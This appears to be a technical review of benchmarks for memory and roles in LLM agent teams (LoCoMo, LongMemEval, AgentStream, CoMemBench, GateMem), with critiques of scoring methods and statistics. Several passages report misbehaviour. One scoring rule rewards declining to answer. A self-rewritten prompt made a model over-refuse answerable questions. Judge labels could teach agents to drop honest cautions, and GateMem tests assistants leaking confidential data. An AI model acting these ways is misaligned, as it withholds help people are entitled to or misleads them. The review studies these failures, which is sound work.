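Most tests of agent memory don't look for changes in safety or roles. They measure something narrower, such as whether a system can recall a fact. At least four questions matter for a team, and a good result on one doesn't settle the others:

| Question | Example in the software team | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system recall a fact? | Which input crashed the ratings program? | Share of correct answers |
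| Does memory improve later tasks? | Does the delivery-time program work the first time? | Task success with and without memory |
| Does a new role improve the team? | Are the programs better after the tester's role prompt changes? | Team success before and after the change |
| Does behaviour stay acceptable? | Does the tester still reject untested code after 100 projects? | Refusals or broken rules on the same requests, repeated over time |

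MorphAgent's profile scores and the believability ratings used for the agents in Smallville can't be used to answer any of these questions, because they measure only how an agent's words come across.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two benchmarks dominate the testing of recall. One of them, LoCoMo, contains ten long synthetic conversations between pairs of people, with 1,986 questions about them. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) describes five types of question: those that need one fact from the conversation, those that combine several facts, those that depend on dates, those that also need general knowledge, and adversarial questions, which have no answer in the conversation. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) quotes a simple factual question, "What pets does Melanie have?", with the reference answer "Two cats and a dog."

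Most recent papers leave out the adversarial questions and use the other 1,540. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), 444 of the 446 adversarial questions have an empty reference answer, so a widely used version of the scoring program can't mark them. Terranova and colleagues accepted any answer containing "no information available", which rewards a system for declining to answer. One small Qwen model with retrieval and stored lessons scored 95.6 on the adversarial questions but 6.5 on questions that combine several facts.

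Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions for *LongMemEval* about a user's chats with an assistant, and hid the relevant chats among unrelated ones. In the shorter version, the chats total about 115,000 tokens. One type of question tests knowledge updates. For example, a user might mention living in Leeds and later mention moving to York, and the system must work out where the user lives now.

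In most recent work, a language model judges the answers on both benchmarks by comparing each one with the reference. On knowledge updates, LongMemEval's judge accepts an answer that gives the new fact even if it also mentions the old one.

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen memory systems with RAW-RAG, a simple search of the unprocessed conversation. In *LycheeMemory V2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that divides a conversation by topic and turns each part into records. All the scores below are for GPT-4.1-mini, and the last row comes from *LycheeMemory V2*.

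| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 80.6% | 65.6% |
| A-Mem | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| Memora | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| EverMemOS | 93.1% | 83.0% |
| RAW-RAG | 93.7% | 87.5% |
| LycheeMemory V2 | 89.2% | 92.2% |

Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because the same model with the whole history in its prompt scored 80.6% on LoCoMo in one paper and 84.8% in the other.

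LoCoMo also has little room left to distinguish between the best systems. *LazyMem* (2026) reports wrong reference answers for 19 LoCoMo questions in an evaluation that apparently used 314. If that 6% rate holds for the whole benchmark, a system that always gave the right answer would score about 94%, which is roughly what the leading systems already score. They reached those scores with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model far behind the best of late 2026.

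### Recall and a team's store

If the coder has stored the bad advice "return 0 for an empty list", a recall test gives full marks to a system that repeats it accurately. In LoCoMo, whatever Melanie said about her pets counts as true, so accurate recall is enough. But what an agent writes to a team's store can be wrong, and another agent may later disagree with it or need only part of it.

Huang and colleagues draw a related distinction between memory that serves a user, such as preferences and personal facts, and memory of an agent's own experience. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with quadratic equations. A system with good recall can repeat the solutions to an equation it has already seen, but it needs the quadratic formula to solve a new one.

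In one study, researchers turned ordinary benchmarks into sequences of tasks and told the memory system after each task whether the answer was correct. On questions and tool use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 without memory, 0.55 with Mem0 and 0.56 with A-Mem, two systems often tested on LoCoMo. With a simple method that retrieves similar past tasks and their outcomes, the model averaged 0.59. That gain depends on reliable feedback, which a team of agents in real use may not get.

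### Scoring a sequence of tasks

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, removed that advantage. Their agents never saw the correct answers and had to learn from what they could observe, such as an error message. The benchmark measures the gain from stored experience:

$$\Delta = \text{Perf}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{Q}, S) - \text{Perf}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{Q}, \varnothing)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the backbone model, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the sequence of tasks, and $S$ is the experience stored so far. In the second term, the agent starts every task with nothing stored ($\varnothing$). A negative $\Delta$ means the stored experience made performance worse.

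The tasks come from six benchmarks, with 50 from each, and cover apps, tool calls, web research, expert questions, software repairs and customer service. An agent can keep a separate store for each benchmark, carry one store through the benchmarks in turn, or work through all the tasks shuffled together. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% without stored experience. These are its scores with four of the five methods tested:

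| Method | What it updates | Separate stores | Benchmarks in turn | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Strategies in the prompt | 47.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% |
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 47.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons from successes and failures | 44.2% | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| AutoSkill | Reusable skills | 42.8% | 43.7% | 43.9% |

Only four of these twelve scores beat the agent with no experience. The highest is A-Mem's 50.4%, and customer service accounts for 4.3 points of its 4.6-point average gain. A-Mem's score on that benchmark rose from 50% with separate stores to 76%, but the 50% is an average of three runs with a spread of ±36.2 points.

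Each of the three runs used a different random order of tasks, so the spread in results reflects both task order and chance. Repeating each order several times would separate the two. When the agent took the benchmarks in turn, customer service always came last, so we can't tell how the agent would have done on it earlier.

### Benchmarks for shared memory

AgentStream tests single agents, while *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests teams on 800 workflows in which agents must pass on some records and ignore others. The average workflow has about ten steps and 18 handoffs between them. Each workflow has a twin that is identical except that one agent also receives a record it shouldn't use, such as an outdated version, an unverified result or the output of a different branch of the work.

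The benchmark's isolation score is the share of agents succeeding without the extra record that still succeed with it. The table compares several kinds of memory in otherwise identical teams running on Qwen3.8-27B.

| What agents can see | Code: workflows completed | Code: isolation | Document search: workflows completed | Document search: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required handoffs only | 0.0% | 89.4% | 2.0% | 60.9% |
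| Everything | 16.0% | 71.9% | 6.0% | 80.6% |
| Shared store, plain retrieval | 18.0% | 73.9% | 8.0% | 75.0% |
| Mem0 | 2.0% | 89.1% | 4.0% | 73.9% |
| A-Mem | 18.4% | 63.9% | 6.0% | 71.9% |

On code, sharing more helped teams finish but made agents easier to mislead, while on document search both scores rose. Judging by the percentages, each column covers about 50 workflows, so 18% is only about nine completed workflows. The isolation scores are also hard to compare because teams complete a different set of the original workflows with each kind of memory.

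*GateMem* covers a different kind of sharing, in which several people use one assistant with a common memory. In its medical cases, a pharmacist may ask for a patient's current medication and should get it, while a relative who asks about a confidential chart should not. The benchmark also tests whether the assistant reveals information after someone has asked it to forget it. Its overall score multiplies three results:

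$$\text{score} = U \times (1 - A) \times (1 - F)$$

$U$ is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers fully, $A$ is the rate of access violations, and $F$ is the rate of failures to forget. With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977, or about 80%, on the medical cases. With A-Mem it scored 47%, because it answered fewer legitimate requests and leaked more.

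Neither benchmark follows a team of agents whose common store grows from one project to the next, which is how G-Memory and LatentMem work.

### Comparisons that a sound test needs

A team with memory may score well for reasons unrelated to memory. Four comparisons rule out the most likely ones:

| Compare the updated team with | Other explanation for a good score |
|---|---|
| The same team without updates | The original team was already good |
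| A single agent with the same budget | The team did more computing |
| The same team with raw history | Plain records would have worked as well |
| Itself, with memory frozen, on unseen tasks | The team had already seen the answers or kept learning during the test |

Tran and Kiela (2026) made the second comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while a team had to divide it. Each question required several facts to answer. The table shows average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models.

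| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Team with assigned roles | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Teams led only when the allowance was too small for useful reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, the role-based and debating teams nearly caught up.

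Their explanation uses a result from information theory. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is the full context and $M$ is the set of messages that agents write from it, then:

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

$I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can omit details from the context, as when Meta-Team's web searcher didn't mention that a word count was an estimate, but it can't add information about the answer that the context lacked. A single agent that uses its context perfectly therefore can't do worse than a team relying on messages drawn from that context.

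Real models don't use context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random words, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that use tools to find new information, and the experiments included neither tools nor long-term memory. For a fair comparison with a team that has memory, the team's budget should also include the tokens it used to learn and to maintain its memory store, and the single agent should get the same learning tasks.

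A team and a single agent can use different numbers of tokens under the same limit. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did alone, but the team scored 28.7% on the harder benchmark, compared with 33.1% for the single agent.

### Raw history as a serious rival

The comparison with raw history is useful only if the search is good. In the LycheeMemory V2 paper, a basic search of the conversation scored 54.4% on LoCoMo. RAW-RAG, which also searches unprocessed text with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 93.7%. The two papers' scoring may differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the 39-point gap.

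RAW-RAG splits the history into overlapping 256-token pieces, retrieves the 128 most similar to the question, and uses a second model to compare each of these with the question and pick the best 15. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that several had used large pieces, retrieved very few of them or skipped the second model, and a memory system can easily beat a search built that way.

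They also tried adding common forms of processing to RAW-RAG on MemoryAgentBench, a broader set of memory tasks. Its score fell from 48.3% to 42.5% with summaries, and to 28.7% when it stored extracted facts instead of the original text. But RAW-RAG does poorly on questions where a change to one fact alters others that depend on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% of these correctly when it was given all the relevant evidence, but only 4% when RAW-RAG had to retrieve it. A software team could have the same problem if a new library made several of its old fixes obsolete.

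### Leakage between learning and testing

Terranova and colleagues ran the frozen-memory comparison on LoCoMo. Their system wrote lessons from the first conversation, and they tested it on the other nine. Adding these lessons to ordinary retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's word-overlap score from 31.8 to 40.7 on questions that require combining facts. Facts about the first pair of speakers can't help with the others, so the model must have learned something about how to answer.

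Such a split can still leak information if the test tasks closely resemble the learning tasks, as they did in ChatDev's experiments. CoMemBench reduces this risk by putting all workflows from the same source on the same side of the split. For a software team, that would mean testing on programs from projects the team had never worked on.

The backbone model may also have seen a benchmark during training. Tran and Kiela tested for this by rewriting the questions. Small wording changes lowered the single Gemini agent's accuracy from 33.1% to 32.6%, while complete rewrites raised it to 35.8%. They take this as a sign of memorisation, but a model that had memorised the questions should do worse on complete rewrites. The complete rewrites may have raised accuracy because they were clearer.

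### Repeating the test and repeating the learning

The AGORA experiments repeatedly test one team after it has finished learning. This shows how much the team's scores vary by chance, but not how much the result would change if the team learned again from the beginning.

Suppose a team scores 49%, 50% and 51% in three tests without updates, an average of 50%. The researchers then let it learn and test it three more times, and it averages 54%. They repeat the whole learning process twice more.

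| Learning run | Scores in three tests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 53, 54, 55 | 54 |
| Second | 47, 48, 49 | 48 |
| Third | 50, 51, 52 | 51 |

Over all three runs, the average is 51, a gain of 1 point with a standard error of about 1.8, so the true gain could easily be zero. The first run alone looks convincing, with a gain of 4 points and a standard error of about 0.8.

More tests of the same team can't solve this problem. If learning runs differ with standard deviation $\sigma_L$ and repeated tests with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, the uncertainty in the average of $L$ learning runs, each tested $K$ times, is:

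$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{LK}}$$

With $\sigma_L = 3$ and $\sigma_T = 1$, the uncertainty is 3.0 points for one learning run tested 100 times and 1.8 points for three learning runs tested once each. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore usually repeat the learning rather than the testing.

Repeated runs should also vary whatever could change the result. Terranova and colleagues ran their experiments five times, and many of GPT-4o mini's scores varied by less than a point. But they always used the same conversation for learning, so the small variation doesn't show what would have happened with a different conversation.

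### What model judges get wrong

The original LoCoMo study scored answers by word overlap (F1). One system answered the question about Melanie's pets with "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." This is correct and contains all five words of the reference answer, but the other eight words count against it. Its precision is 5/13 and its recall is 1, so with every word counted:

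$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.385 \times 1}{0.385 + 1} \approx 0.56$$

On LoCoMo, a model judge can accept answers that the older scoring method rejects. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scored one set of answers both ways, and the results differed by 27.5 points, so old and new scores are hard to compare. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists the 2024 results as 41.4% for the best retrieval system and 87.9% for people. Recent systems score above 90%, but with a model judge, so those scores don't show that the systems have overtaken people.

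Judges also differ. *Synthius-Mem* notes that Mem0 instructs its judge to be generous, while another system's judge uses a five-point scale. For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. In *A-TMA* (2026), a judge that could also label answers "partially correct" agreed with a person on only 72% of 50 LoCoMo answers, and most of the disagreements were over partial credit.

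Some judging errors follow a pattern. For *LazyMem*, three experts checked every label the judge gave. The judge sometimes rejected a correct answer because the system had added a caution such as "no exact date is given". An agent that learned from such labels could start leaving out honest cautions.

In all of these checks, the judge could compare answers with a reference or a list of requirements. The checks therefore provide little evidence that judges are reliable when they grade a team's communication or the quality of a role prompt, where no correct answer exists.

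### When memory pays for itself

LycheeMemory V2 spends about 204,000 tokens on building its memory of an average LoCoMo conversation and then about 4,000 on each question. A-Mem spends about 1.46 million and 5,600. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt costs about 16,000 tokens per question and needs no preparation. The number of questions at which memory becomes cheaper is:

$$n = \frac{\text{tokens to build the memory}}{\text{tokens to read everything} - \text{tokens per question with memory}}$$

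If all tokens count equally, LycheeMemory V2 starts to save tokens after about 17 questions and A-Mem after about 140. LoCoMo has about 154 scored questions per conversation, so both save tokens there. A team that consults a project's record five times would not save any.

Processing also takes time. When Bao and colleagues gave several systems a conversation of nearly a million tokens, RAW-RAG stored it in 20 minutes, the next fastest system took more than three hours, and Memora took 27 hours. If the tester's warning takes that long to store, the coder may repeat the bug in the meantime.

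### What tests of roles leave out

No benchmark tests role changes the way LoCoMo tests long-term memory. Researchers usually rewrite the roles and check whether the team's score rises, which is also how a held-out gate works. But in RoleFlow, adding new roles with only generic prompts still gave at least half of the benefit, so a higher score doesn't show that agents followed their new instructions.

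A direct test would measure the behaviour that the role prescribes. If the tester's new prompt requires it to try unusual inputs, researchers could run it with the old and new prompts, keep its memory the same, and count how many functions it tests with an empty list under each.

Such a test could also reveal side effects. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite its own instructions after seeing its mistakes on the first LoCoMo conversation. On the other nine, its score for recognising unanswerable questions rose from 84 to 93, but its score on questions that combine facts fell from 32 to 13. The new instructions had apparently made it too ready to say it had no information. The same method improved its meeting summaries, so the effect of a rewritten prompt can depend heavily on the task.

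Researchers also rarely test whether agents keep their roles when the task changes. The MorphAgent paper describes switching teams from programming to mathematics, but it measures correct answers, not whether each agent kept to its role. For example, the software team's tester might try unusual inputs on programs that calculate averages but approve a login page after one normal attempt.

One experiment could cover both gaps. Researchers would freeze the team's memory, run the team with the old and new role prompts on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and record the tester's behaviour and the quality of the programs. If the tester tried more unusual inputs but the programs were no better, it would have followed a role that didn't help. If the programs improved while the tester's behaviour stayed the same, the benefit must have come from something other than a change in that behaviour.
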